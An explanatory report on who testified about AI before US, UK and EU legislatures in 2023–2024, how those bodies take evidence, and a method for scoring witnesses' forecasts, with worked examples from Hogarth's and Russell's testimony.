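# Who testified before legislatures on AI in 2023 and 2024, and which claims held up

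## How legislatures take evidence, and where AI stood in 2023

In 2023 and 2024, committees of the US Congress, the UK Parliament and the European Parliament questioned company executives, researchers, officials and campaigners about artificial intelligence (AI). The American company OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months legislators wanted to know what AI could do, what it would do next and whether they should regulate it. Work in Brussels had begun earlier, with the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act in April 2021. Witnesses described the current state of AI and made forecasts, many of them for the following two or three years. That period is now over or nearly over, so readers can compare the forecasts with what happened.

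Testimony is what a witness tells a legislative committee, aloud or in writing. The UK Parliament usually calls it oral or written evidence. The three legislatures take testimony under different rules, which affect who gets to testify, how exactly a later reader can check what a witness said, and what a witness risks by lying.

### The US Congress

People can testify to a congressional committee only if it invites them. According to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a Congressional Research Service guide to arranging witnesses, committee aides look for candidates and often interview them before the chair sends a formal invitation. Committees can subpoena reluctant witnesses, but most people accept because a hearing lets them publicise their views.

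The majority party controls the hearing schedule. Under Senate rules, minority members of any committee except Appropriations can call witnesses on at least one day of hearings, but they seldom invoke this right, and the two sides usually agree on the list informally. Minority members in the House have a similar right, which the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) describes as mainly an incentive for the majority to include the minority's view from the start. Even so, a committee may invite only people who share one opinion, and it may include a celebrity to attract the press. The AI witnesses were people whom members and their staff wanted to hear, so they are a poor sample of informed opinion, and any percentage calculated from the witness list reflects who was invited as much as what experts think.

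A Senate witness files written testimony at least a day ahead and gives only a short summary of it aloud. Senators then take turns asking questions, in several committees for five minutes each, and can send more afterwards for written reply, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide to testimony, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). A company can review its prepared statement and written replies line by line before filing them, but its witness must answer spoken questions on the spot, sometimes under pressure from a senator. Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, collected the transcripts of 16,130 congressional hearings and trained classifiers to guess a questioner's party from a question's wording alone. The classifiers were right 59 per cent of the time, 8 points better than always guessing the more common party, and over 70 per cent of the time in some committees.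 The average effect is small, and the transcripts stop before the AI hearings of 2023, but the result is still a reason to give less weight to a claim that a witness merely agreed to than to one that the witness volunteered.

Senate committees must post a transcript or a recording of a public hearing within 21 business days. The official text can take much longer, between two months and two years according to Rudra and colleagues. Until it appears, readers have the video and unofficial texts such as Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing of 16 May 2023, which carries a warning to check quotations against the video. That text does contain errors, such as "dally" for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E and "young" for the psychologist Carl Jung.

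Most Senate committees rarely swear in witnesses at hearings about legislation, reserving the oath for investigations and confirmation hearings. The Judiciary Committee swears in its witnesses by custom, so Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified under oath on 16 May, as did Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus.

A material false statement under oath is perjury, which carries up to five years in prison. The general offence of making false statements, section 1001 of the federal criminal code, needs no oath and ordinarily carries the same maximum (Congressional Research Service, 2024). After the Supreme Court narrowed the section in 1995, Congress extended it again to its own business. For committees, however, the new text covers "any investigation or review", according to the Department of Justice, and it is arguable whether a hearing that only gathers ideas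 for a bill is either.

Perjury requires that the witness did not believe the statement, so witnesses cannot be prosecuted for an honest mistake or merely because a forecast failed. A finding in this report that events contradicted a witness is therefore not an accusation of lying.

### The UK Parliament

Select committees in the UK Parliament take evidence through inquiries. A committee, which is a small cross-party group of members of the House of Commons or the House of Lords, picks a subject and publishes a list of questions. Under the House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022), anyone may answer in writing, without an invitation or credentials, and the committee publishes most of the submissions. Members read them and choose people to question in person, sometimes because a submission interested them and sometimes to fill a gap. The written evidence can therefore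 come from people no committee would have thought to invite, but members choose who gives oral evidence, as they do in Washington.

The oral sessions consist almost entirely of questions. Commons committees generally prefer no opening statements and don't allow slides. According to the House of Lords guide for witnesses (2018), a witness in the Lords may speak for up to two minutes first and normally receives a list of likely questions during the week before. Answers there can therefore be more rehearsed than they sound. The Commons puts transcripts online within days. If a witness got something wrong, the correction appears as a footnote or a separate document, and the witness cannot rewrite the transcript itself.

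The committee usually ends by publishing a report with recommendations. It cannot make anyone follow them, but the government is supposed to reply in writing within two months. The Lords put mild pressure on the government by listing overdue replies in the House's business paper every Monday, as set out in the *Select committees* chapter of their procedural handbook.

UK Parliament's *Large language models* inquiry matters most for checking forecasts about AI, because the Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked what had to happen "over the next 1–3 years", a period that had ended by autumn 2026. The committee accepted written evidence until 5 September 2023 and then questioned developers, regulators and ministers.

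An 1871 statute allows any Commons committee to take evidence on oath, and a sworn witness who wilfully gives false evidence faces the penalties for perjury. Commons committees rarely use this power. Lords committees on public matters can take evidence on oath only if the House of Lords authorises them.

A witness who knowingly misleads a committee while not under oath commits a contempt of Parliament, though it is hard to say what the consequences would be. The BBC's *How can select committees avoid being misled?* found that the most recent precedent in Erskine May, the standard manual of parliamentary procedure, dated from 1946–47. Parliamentary privilege prevents anyone from using formal evidence as the basis of a civil or criminal case against the witness, which makes it easier for witnesses to speak candidly, and presumably carelessly too. According to UK Parliament's *Privilege, confidentiality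 and FOI for select committees*, this protection is meant to keep threats of legal action from obstructing committees.

### The European Parliament

Members of the European Parliament hear outsiders in two main ways. Under the rules in force in May 2023, a committee could invite anyone to attend a meeting and speak (European Parliament, 2023). When a commissioner or an executive comes this way and takes members' questions, the agenda usually lists the item as an exchange of views. A committee can also organise a larger hearing of experts if it considers the hearing essential to its work and the Bureau, which governs the Parliament's internal matters, approves. Most committees hold hearings regularly, according to the European Parliament's *Hearings* page, so the "essential" requirement has not proved hard to meet.

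The rule on these invitations contains no criteria for choosing speakers. In practice the coordinators, one member from each political group, have a large say. The Good Lobby (2025), a campaign group founded by the law professor Alberto Alemanno, complained that the constitutional affairs committee invited him to a hearing in March 2025, told him that the coordinators had endorsed his name, and withdrew the invitation within hours. This is one side's account, and it concerns a different subject and a later year than the AI hearings, but it illustrates how little an outsider can learn about why one expert spoke and another did not.

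The written record is less detailed than in London or Washington. The rules require minutes for the members' approval but make verbatim reports optional. Committees publish programmes and speakers' contributions for their hearings, but to follow an exchange of views, a reader often has to watch the recording.

Ordinary European Parliament committees do not swear in witnesses. Since 16 July 2024, the Parliament's president has been able to invite witnesses before a committee of inquiry to testify under oath (Mańko, 2024, *The European Parliament's new Rules of Procedure*). Witnesses may refuse, but the committee formally notes the refusal. The change does not affect ordinary AI hearings, because committees of inquiry investigate alleged breaches or maladministration of EU law under the Parliament's current rules (European Parliament, 2025).

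Speakers also face little penalty for false statements. An earlier inquiry, into the British insurer Equitable Life, complained in its report that there were "no sanctions for giving false testimony", as quoted by EUobserver. In a 2012 European Parliament debate on stronger powers of inquiry, one speaker held that the member states would have to enact any such sanctions. The 2024 reform let the president press people who refuse to cooperate with a committee, including by requesting the withdrawal of their long-term access badges, which may matter to lobbyists. The measure does not apply to people who appear and misinform the members.

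### Public hearings and closed forums

The great majority of congressional hearings are public, but a Senate committee can vote to close one for reasons specified in Senate rules (Congressional Research Service, 2010). The committee normally still keeps a transcript or recording of a closed session, unless a majority of its members votes not to. The European Parliament's procedure for confidential information is stricter. Those present may not take notes, and the minutes omit the discussion.

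Legislators arrange closed forums outside committee procedure, so the people who attend are participants rather than witnesses. They take no oath, and nobody has to keep a transcript. The main example is the series of AI Insight Forums that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened in the autumn of 2023 with executives, researchers and representatives of unions and civil society groups. The public can read the participants' written statements but knows the conversation only through what people chose to tell reporters afterwards, which deserves less weight than a transcript.

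### The words witnesses used

Most of the testimony concerned large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is an LLM, and ChatGPT is a product that runs on LLMs. Developers find out what an LLM can do by testing it after training, because they do not program its abilities individually. This is one reason informed people disagreed so widely about what the next model would be able to do.

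A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in May 2023 but is now far behind the frontier, so the meaning of a 2023 warning about "frontier models" depends on which models the speaker could have meant.

Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model, called its parameters or weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies. Witnesses often called these models "open source", although strictly that term would also cover the code and perhaps the training data.

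Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, often counted in arithmetic operations. In May 2023, Altman proposed that the government consider licensing models above "a threshold of capabilities", which would require developers to get official permission before building or releasing them. Compute appealed to legislators because developers can estimate it before a model exists, when capabilities are hard to measure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, made developers report on models that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>.

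Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Witnesses defined it differently, some by economic value and others by whether it matches a human mind in all areas. The same predicted date for AGI can therefore be right under one definition and wrong under another.

### May 2023 and December 2026

Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing of 16 May 2023 by playing a recording of an AI-generated imitation of his voice. Voice-cloning software trained on his floor speeches had produced the audio, and ChatGPT had written the text when he asked it how he would open the hearing. The recording illustrated what the technology did well six months after ChatGPT's launch, which included writing fluent prose in a requested style and convincingly imitating a known person. Senator Dick Durbin mentioned that AI could now turn a sketch of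 a website on a napkin into working code. Altman described how the app Be My Eyes used GPT-4 to interpret images and help visually impaired people find their way around.

The models' failures were just as plain. OpenAI had reported in March that GPT-4 scored near the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, but it earned only 30 points out of 150 on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for American school pupils, which is less than the 37.5 points given for a blank paper. In May a federal judge in New York demanded an explanation from lawyers whose brief cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Models mostly answered one request at a time and could not work for long unsupervised. Altman told the senators that OpenAI's tools might one day help to make new discoveries or cure cancer, but could not do so yet.

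Blumenthal guessed that in a decade people would look back on GPT-4 as they did on the first mobile phones, but it took only three and a half years. In December 2026 the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams. They plan a job, use a computer to carry it out and check the result. They often complete programming work that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They have also settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, a subject in which GPT-4 once scored lower than a blank answer sheet would have. More than a billion people use AI. Developers still lack reliable ways to make these systems do what people intend and to notice when they don't.

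## How to classify witnesses and score their claims

An auditor who checks testimony from 2023 and 2024 against later events has to decide whom each witness was speaking for, which of their statements could turn out true or false, and what evidence would settle each one. Any of these decisions can change the result, so the auditor should make them before looking up what happened.

### Affiliation and expertise

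A single label such as "industry" or "academic" mixes whom witnesses work for with what they know, so each witness needs a label for affiliation and another for expertise. Affiliation is the kind of organisation that employed the witness when they testified: a company, trade body, university, think tank, civil society group, union or government. Expertise is the kind of knowledge the witness has, which may come from building AI systems, studying the systems, studying their effects on people, specialising in law or policy, or working in a trade that AI is changing. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, both spoke for companies. But Smith is a lawyer and Amodei is a researcher who led the development of large models, so Smith is the better guide to liability law and Amodei to what the next model may be able to do.

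Reasonable people can get very different totals when coding witnesses by affiliation, even though it looks easier than scoring their claims. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, beginning with Altman's appearance on 16 May 2023. Leach assigned each of the 21 witnesses to one or more interest groups, then went through the 15 hours of testimony and marked passages of about three lines that expressed recurring ideas. The three that stood out were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that the success of American AI companies serves American values. According to Leach, industry representatives put these ideas forward and senators took them up.

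Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. How well that description fits depends on who counts.

| Who counts as technology industry | Witnesses added | Total | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People Leach codes only as technology industry | Altman, Montgomery, Amodei, Dally, Smith, Ahmed, Colman, Gupta | 8 | 38% |
| Also the academics whom Leach codes as industry too | Marcus, Bengio | 10 | 48% |
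| Also an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face | Mitchell | 11 | 52% |
| Also two people who had left OpenAI | Toner, Saunders | 13 | 62% |
| Also a former employee of Meta | Harris | 14 | 67% |

The jump from 38 to 67 per cent comes entirely from definitions. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Gary Marcus of New York University had both co-founded AI companies, which is presumably why Leach gives them two labels. Both also spent much of their testimony warning about the industry's products. Helen Toner had been on OpenAI's board and William Saunders on its technical staff, and the subcommittee invited them as critics with inside knowledge. An "industry" total that includes them counts people who are familiar with AI companies, whether or not they are loyal to them.

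Leach's appendix supports the first four rows but not the last. It codes David Evan Harris as "Academia, formerly Civil Society" and omits his earlier job at Meta, on which the figure of 14 depends. In the main text, Leach writes that industry representatives "made up ten of sixteen participants". The ten matches the second row, but the sixteen must be a mistake, because each hearing had three or four witnesses and no combination of complete hearings adds up to sixteen. Using 21 as the total lowers the industry share from 63 to 48 per cent.

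The eight people in the first row also don't exactly match the current company staff. Margaret Mitchell was working for Hugging Face when she testified, and Roger Lynch ran the magazine publisher Condé Nast. Classified by employer on the day they testified, the 21 witnesses were ten company staff, two heads of trade bodies, five university professors, one person each from a think tank, a civil society group and a state government, and Saunders, whom Leach lists only by his former job. None came from a union. The ten company staff are again 48 per cent of the witnesses, but they are not the same ten people as in the second row.

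Even an accurate count of company staff groups together people with opposed interests. Lynch and the two trade bodies complained about how AI developers used their members' work. Three of the eight people in the first row ran small companies that cloned voices or detected deepfakes, so they had a commercial reason to stress a danger that Microsoft might prefer to play down. An auditor therefore needs to record what each witness stood to gain, and from whom.

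Financial ties belong in that note, separate from affiliation. At the hearing of 25 July 2023, Senator Josh Hawley pressed Amodei about Google's share of Anthropic. Amodei guessed that it was in the "low double digits" and agreed that press reports of a $300 million investment for at least 10 per cent sounded broadly correct. Neil Lawrence told a Lords committee in September 2023 that he was speaking independently of his university, Cambridge, where he holds a professorship named after Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Ian Hogarth, who appeared at the same session as chair of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, was also an experienced investor in AI companies. He belongs under government, with his investments listed in the note.

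The choice of witnesses also affects what a committee learns. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), by Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You, uses records of more than 74,000 congressional hearings held between 1960 and 2018. It finds that different types of witness supply different amounts of analytical information, and that partisan considerations affect whom committees turn to. In the AI hearings, the subject also shaped the panel. The January 2024 session on journalism, for example, had no witness from an AI developer. If company staff have a better or worse record than academics, part of the difference may come from the questions committees asked them. Comparing witnesses who addressed the same question reduces that problem but leaves fewer claims to compare.

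### Five kinds of statement

*Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, records four kinds of statement in Amodei's opening remarks on 25 July. He said current AI tools could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, "albeit incompletely and unreliably", which is a claim about a present fact. He said Anthropic had built protections into its own models and briefed government officials, which is a fact about the speaker. He warned that extrapolating to the systems expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing steps. He also asked Congress to require safety tests before companies release new models, which is a policy request. The fifth and last kind is a plain prediction, such as Hogarth's forecast of how many large models would exist by a certain month.

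An auditor has to judge a claim about a present fact by whether it was true on the day the witness made it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in his July 2023 testimony that LLMs still could not add long numbers correctly. Later models can, but his claim should be checked against how well models added in July 2023.

Witnesses' claims about themselves or their companies are often the easiest to check, because researchers can compare them with the company's contracts, filings and later conduct. They are also the hardest to excuse when wrong, since a chief executive should know what the company does.

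A conditional warning uses "could", "might" or "if". If the condition never occurs, the warning remains untested. If a witness says that AI will swing an election unless Congress requires labels, and Congress requires them, an uneventful election does not show that the witness was wrong.

Policy requests are neither true nor false, so we score only any factual claims they rest on. Bengio urged governments to stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models, and argued that this was feasible because very few companies could build them. We score his claim about the number of companies, but not his request. For the same reason, we don't treat a change of policy as a false statement. Altman proposed licensing in 2023 and opposed government approval of models two years later. The public may learn something about OpenAI from the reversal, but it doesn't make his earlier proposal false.

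Two careful readers will sometimes disagree on this kind of sorting. For *CoCoHD*, Hiray, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two people independently label each of 1,000 sentences from House energy hearings by its stance on fossil fuels, and a third person settled any conflicts. Leach worked alone, so readers cannot tell how many of the marked passages a second coder would also have picked. An auditor working alone can partly compensate by giving the exact words and the reasons for each label, so that others can dispute particular decisions.

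### Wording, horizon and evidence

Before judging a claim, an auditor writes down what the witness said, the date by which it had to come true, and what evidence will count.

The wording of a claim should come from the official transcript where there is one, with every "probably" and "may" left in. The time limit should be the one the witness gave. If the witness gave a range, the far end is fairest, so Amodei's two to three years ran out in July 2026. Sometimes the time limit comes from the question, so an undated answer to the Lords inquiry about what LLMs would do next falls under the inquiry's three-year limit. An undated claim made in a general hearing has no time limit, and a scorer who chooses one afterwards can easily pick a date that makes the claim look right or wrong.

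The claim "AI will replace many jobs" can be scored true or false depending on whether the auditor uses layoffs that employers blame on AI, hiring rates for young workers, or total employment. The auditor should use the measure closest to the witness's own words, even if another measure has changed more.

A claim then receives one of five verdicts:

- Borne out: by the horizon, the evidence showed that the claim was true as the witness worded it.
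- Partly borne out: a substantial part held and another part failed, or the event happened but clearly late.
- Contradicted: the horizon has passed, and the claim is false on any fair reading.
- Still open: the horizon lies in the future, or the existing evidence is too thin or too divided to settle the matter.
- Not checkable: no realistic evidence could show the claim to be false.

The boundary between open and uncheckable claims can shift. A claim about a company's unreleased models is open if the company may one day publish its tests, and uncheckable in practice if nobody outside the company will ever be able to check it.

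### Where scoring goes wrong

Hindsight makes outcomes look more predictable than they were. In an experiment that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about an obscure historical conflict, and some also learned how it had ended. Those who knew the ending judged it more likely, and they were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. The effect is especially strong with AI, because progress since 2023 makes bold forecasts from that year look obvious and cautious ones look foolish. Writing down the test for a claim before checking the outcome helps. It also helps to ask whether informed people disagreed about the claim when the witness made it, since a witness can get a perfect record by predicting only what nobody doubts.

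Hedging can protect a claim from any outcome. Sherman Kent, a founder of modern American intelligence analysis, found that colleagues who had all agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility" meant anything from a 20 to an 80 per cent chance. Amodei's phrase "a substantial risk" is as vague. If no biological attack takes place, he can say that a substantial risk is not a certainty. But his warning also concerns what AI systems will be able to do, and tests of later models can show whether they supply the missing steps, even if no terrorist uses them. A good way to treat a hedged claim is to score any part that can be tested, and to mark the claim uncheckable only if there is none.

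The political scientist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from several hundred experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He found that those whose forecasts failed often insisted that they had almost been right or had only got the timing wrong. Sometimes they are correct, so a claim that comes true late can earn a partial verdict. Without a time limit, though, an auditor could excuse any missed forecast as early.

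People sometimes prevent a predicted harm by acting on the warning. Amodei told the senators what Anthropic had done to reduce the biological risk, and other companies added protections too, so the absence of an attack counts less against him than it would if everyone had ignored him. But any witness whose predicted disaster does not happen can claim credit for preventing it. That claim deserves weight if someone took a specific step that could plausibly have prevented the disaster. It also helps to check cases the precaution did not cover. If ChatGPT's safeguards prevented some harm, that harm should be more common among users of open-weight models with their safeguards removed.

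An auditor who relies on senators' summaries may score claims the witnesses didn't make. Blumenthal opened the July hearing by telling the witnesses that "a number of you have put the timeline at 2 years" before the most severe biological dangers appeared, and added that it might be less. A few minutes later, Amodei gave a timeline of two to three years and called the danger a risk. He was the only one of the three witnesses to give a date for it in his opening remarks. Leach found the same problem with claims about benefits. Altman had spoken of curing cancer only as a hope for later systems, but Blumenthal afterwards listed it among AI's "enormously productive uses".

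### A forecast of ten models

Hogarth's prediction to the Lords illustrates the whole procedure because it is short and gives a number and a date. On 12 September 2023, Lord Hall of Birkenhead asked him whether the cost of ever larger models would leave fewer countries and companies able to build them. Hogarth replied that compute was also getting cheaper, which allowed more developers to build them. According to UK Parliament's transcript, he said that GPT-4 was the only model of its scale when OpenAI trained it, and that "there will probably be 10 by the middle of next year".

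The ten includes GPT-4, because the sentence starts from one. The deadline is 30 June 2024, nine and a half months after the hearing. "Scale" means training compute, since Hogarth had just been talking about its price. There is no official register of training runs and OpenAI never published GPT-4's compute, so the best evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the compute used to train publicly known models.

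Epoch searched the releases of leading developers, the top of the benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded large models. It calculated a model's compute from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips used and for how long, if the developer had disclosed those figures. Otherwise, it inferred compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this inference on models whose compute it already knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for GPT-4, and its table *Compute-intensive models* gives a likely range of 0.8 to 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

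The table also has release dates, so anyone can count the models that existed by the end of June 2024. The total depends on how close to GPT-4 a model has to be to be included.

| Meaning of "GPT-4 scale" | Models by 30 June 2024 | Release of the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about half of GPT-4's estimate | 13 | 7 March 2024 |
| The same, without three doubtful cases | 10 | 20 June 2024 |
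| At least 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, GPT-4's full estimate | 5 | 28 October 2024 |

The 13 models came from eight developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, NVIDIA, China's Zhipu AI and the oil company Saudi Aramco. Three may not belong in the count. Aramco unveiled its model but did not release it. GPT-4 Turbo may not have come from a new training run. Inflection said Inflection-2.5 used only 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, but Epoch lists it at 10<sup>25</sup> because it outperformed a predecessor that had used that much. The count leaves out Sora, the video generator OpenAI previewed in February 2024. Epoch suspects it passed the threshold but cannot give a figure.

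The looser reading fits Hogarth's words better. He had been speaking in orders of magnitude, and since OpenAI kept the figure secret, he is very unlikely to have meant that a model at 90 per cent of GPT-4's compute would not qualify. The evidence is also too imprecise for the strict reading. If the estimates for the other models are right, the number that had matched GPT-4 by June 2024 ranges from 14, if GPT-4 used the lowest amount in Epoch's range, to only one, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, if it used the highest.

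Five of the 13 estimates come purely from benchmark scores, so for those models "GPT-4 scale" partly means "about as good as GPT-4". This matters less here than it would in a study of computing budgets, because Hogarth's point was that the capabilities were spreading. The verdict is "borne out", though on the strictest reading the forecast was four months late, which would make it "partly borne out".

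The evidence used to score a claim like Hogarth's should date from at least several months after the claim's horizon. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, an Epoch report from April 2024, listed GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra as the two largest models in their database and had no estimates yet for Claude 3 or Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had come out only weeks earlier. An auditor relying on that list would have thought Hogarth far off. A year later, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the number of public models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations at about 30. They left 2024 out of the data behind their forecast because new models take some months to enter the database.

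The score for Hogarth's forecast also depends on how models are counted. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts training runs, not products, so DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built by training its V3 model further, does not count separately from V3. Counting every version on sale would give a higher total and make the forecast easier to meet.

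The second number in Hogarth's answer has less support. He made a claim about the present, that there "must be 100-plus" models on the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. Seven months later, Rahman and colleagues could confirm only 81 models above 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a lower threshold than GPT-3's scale, and listed another 86 that might have passed it. Hogarth's claim is true only if many of the unconfirmed models qualify and already existed in September 2023. Public records don't show whether that is so, and the claim is still open, though the confirmed cases suggest an overestimate.

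Hogarth's successful forecast deserves moderate credit. Rahman and colleagues found that at earlier scales other developers had also followed the first model at an increasing rate, so he was predicting that a known pattern would continue. Several companies were presumably already preparing their models when he spoke. His success over nine months is weak evidence for the much larger forecast he made in the same answer, about how much compute would grow over a decade. That forecast cannot be scored until 2033.

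### A value of $14 quadrillion

Russell's best-known number cannot be scored. "If we succeed, the upside could be enormous," he told senators in July 2023, and he estimated the cash value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach calculated that this was 222 times the value of the US stock market and noted that Russell did not explain in the hearing how he reached his estimate.

He had explained it on paper. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, imagined using general-purpose AI to raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living. He equated that with a roughly tenfold increase in world output, and gave its net present value as about $14 quadrillion. Net present value is the single sum today that is worth as much as a stream of future income, after reducing each later payment by a yearly discount rate. For a constant income that never ends, the formula is simple:

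present value = yearly income ÷ discount rate

The testimony gives no discount rate, but a rate of 5 per cent reproduces its figure of $14 quadrillion. If world output rose tenfold from a little under $80 trillion a year, the gain would be about $700 trillion a year, which at that rate is worth 700 ÷ 0.05 = 14,000 trillion dollars. The same gain is worth about $23 quadrillion at 3 per cent and $10 quadrillion at 7 per cent.

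The $14 quadrillion figure is therefore a reasonable calculation about a hypothetical world, and Leach's remark holds only for the spoken testimony. Even so, no event could prove the figure wrong, because it applies only if researchers build AGI, has no date, and describes what people could do with the technology, not what they will do. If AGI arrived and world output barely rose for ten years, Russell could reply that the benefits were still to come or that governments had wasted them. Unlike a forecast that world output would double by 2035, the figure can't be checked, so it counts as neither a success nor a failure in Russell's record.

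## Witnesses before the US Congress

Congress has no committee for AI, so in 2023 any committee with an interest in the subject could hold its own hearing, and 18 did. TRP's *Federal Activity Tracker* (2024) lists 37 AI hearings in 2023 and two on 10 January 2024, when its coverage ends. The Senate Judiciary Committee held seven of the 39, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held five each. Of the 37 hearings in 2023, 23 took place in September or later. On 8 November two Senate committees questioned witnesses about AI while Schumer was hosting two of his closed forums.

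Totals like this depend on what the compiler counts as an AI hearing. The tracker includes a House Judiciary session on China and intellectual property whose title does not mention AI. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, included 28 hearings in its study of the same year. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* counted eight more hearings after Altman's, and the tracker also lists eight between 17 May and 25 July 2023. None of these counts covers witnesses, so finding out who spoke requires going through the panels one at a time.

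### Twelve hearings

The twelve hearings in the table stand out for the prominence of their witnesses or the range of subjects they covered. The table gives each witness's affiliation and main expertise after their name: law or policy, a trade that AI is changing, building AI systems, studying those systems, or studying their effects on people.

| Date | Committee and subject | Witnesses (affiliation; expertise) |
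|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2023 | House Oversight: advances in AI | Eric Schmidt (Special Competitive Studies Project; building), Aleksander Mądry (MIT; systems), Scott Crowder (IBM; building), Merve Hickok (Center for AI and Digital Policy; policy) |
| 19 April 2023 | Senate Armed Services: military uses | Jason Matheny (RAND; policy), Shyam Sankar (Palantir; building), Josh Lospinoso (Shift5; building) |
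| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary: rules for AI | Sam Altman (OpenAI; building), Christina Montgomery (IBM; policy), Gary Marcus (New York University; systems) |
| 22 June 2023 | House Science: innovation and the national interest | Jason Matheny (RAND; policy), Shahin Farshchi (Lux Capital; investing), Clement Delangue (Hugging Face; building), Rumman Chowdhury (Harvard; effects), Dewey Murdick (Center for Security and Emerging Technology; policy) |
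| 12 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary: copyright | Ben Brooks (Stability AI; policy), Dana Rao (Adobe; law), Matthew Sag (Emory University; law), Karla Ortiz (concept artist; trade), Jeffrey Harleston (Universal Music; law) |
| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary: principles for regulation | Dario Amodei (Anthropic; building), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal; systems), Stuart Russell (Berkeley; systems) |
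| 12 September 2023 | Senate Judiciary: legislating on AI | William Dally (NVIDIA; building), Brad Smith (Microsoft; law), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University; law) |
| 31 October 2023 | Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions: work | Josh Lannin (Workday; building), Mary Kate Morley Ryan (Accenture; effects), Bradford Newman (Baker McKenzie; law), Tyrance Billingsley (Black Tech Street; effects) |
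| 6 December 2023 | House Oversight: White House policy | Samuel Hammond (Foundation for American Innovation; policy), Daniel Ho (Stanford; law), Kate Goodloe (BSA, a software trade body; policy), Ross Nodurft (Alliance for Digital Innovation; policy), Rumman Chowdhury (Harvard; effects) |
| 30 April 2024 | Senate Judiciary: digital replicas | Robert Kyncl (Warner Music; trade), FKA twigs (singer; trade), Duncan Crabtree-Ireland (the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; trade), Ben Sheffner (Motion Picture Association; law), Graham Davies (Digital Media Association; policy), Lisa Ramsey (University of San Diego; law) |
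| 4 June 2024 | Joint Economic Committee: growth and government | Brian Miller (American Enterprise Institute; trade, as a doctor), Adam Thierer (R Street Institute; policy), Ayanna Howard (Ohio State University; systems), Jennifer Gaudioso (Sandia National Laboratories; building) |
| 17 September 2024 | Senate Judiciary: insiders | Helen Toner (Center for Security and Emerging Technology; policy), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI; building), Margaret Mitchell (Hugging Face; systems), David Evan Harris (California Initiative for Technology and Democracy; policy) |

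The table contains 49 appearances by 47 people, since Matheny and Chowdhury each appear twice. Company staff made 18 of them, or 37 per cent, and adding the four people from trade bodies brings the business share to 45 per cent. University staff made eleven appearances, people at think tanks eight, and one witness spoke for a union. The table covers only a dozen hand-picked hearings, so these shares are not a reliable guide to the others.

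Specialists in law or policy were the largest group by expertise, with 22 appearances. People who build AI systems made 11 appearances. They included Schmidt, a computer scientist who had run Google, and Gaudioso, who directs computing research at a national laboratory. Some of these labels are debatable. Schmidt, for example, appeared as chair of a nonprofit he had founded to work on AI and other emerging technologies, and his knowledge of building systems came from an earlier career.

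### What the committees wanted to know

Nancy Mace opened the House Oversight hearing in March 2023 by reading a statement and then revealing that ChatGPT had written it, two months before Blumenthal played his cloned voice. It was her subcommittee's first hearing of the new Congress. The House Oversight Committee's official record, *Advances in AI* (2023), shows that she also put all four witnesses under oath, as the Senate Judiciary Committee does. In December, the subcommittee held another AI hearing to examine President Biden's executive order.

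The armed services committees called several people whose companies sold software to the military. These witnesses knew how the military buys and uses software, and they stood to gain if it bought more. Sankar's employer, Palantir, and Scale AI were both large Pentagon contractors. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, testified to a House Armed Services subcommittee on 18 July 2023 with Haniyeh Mahmoudian of the AI company DataRobot and Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute.

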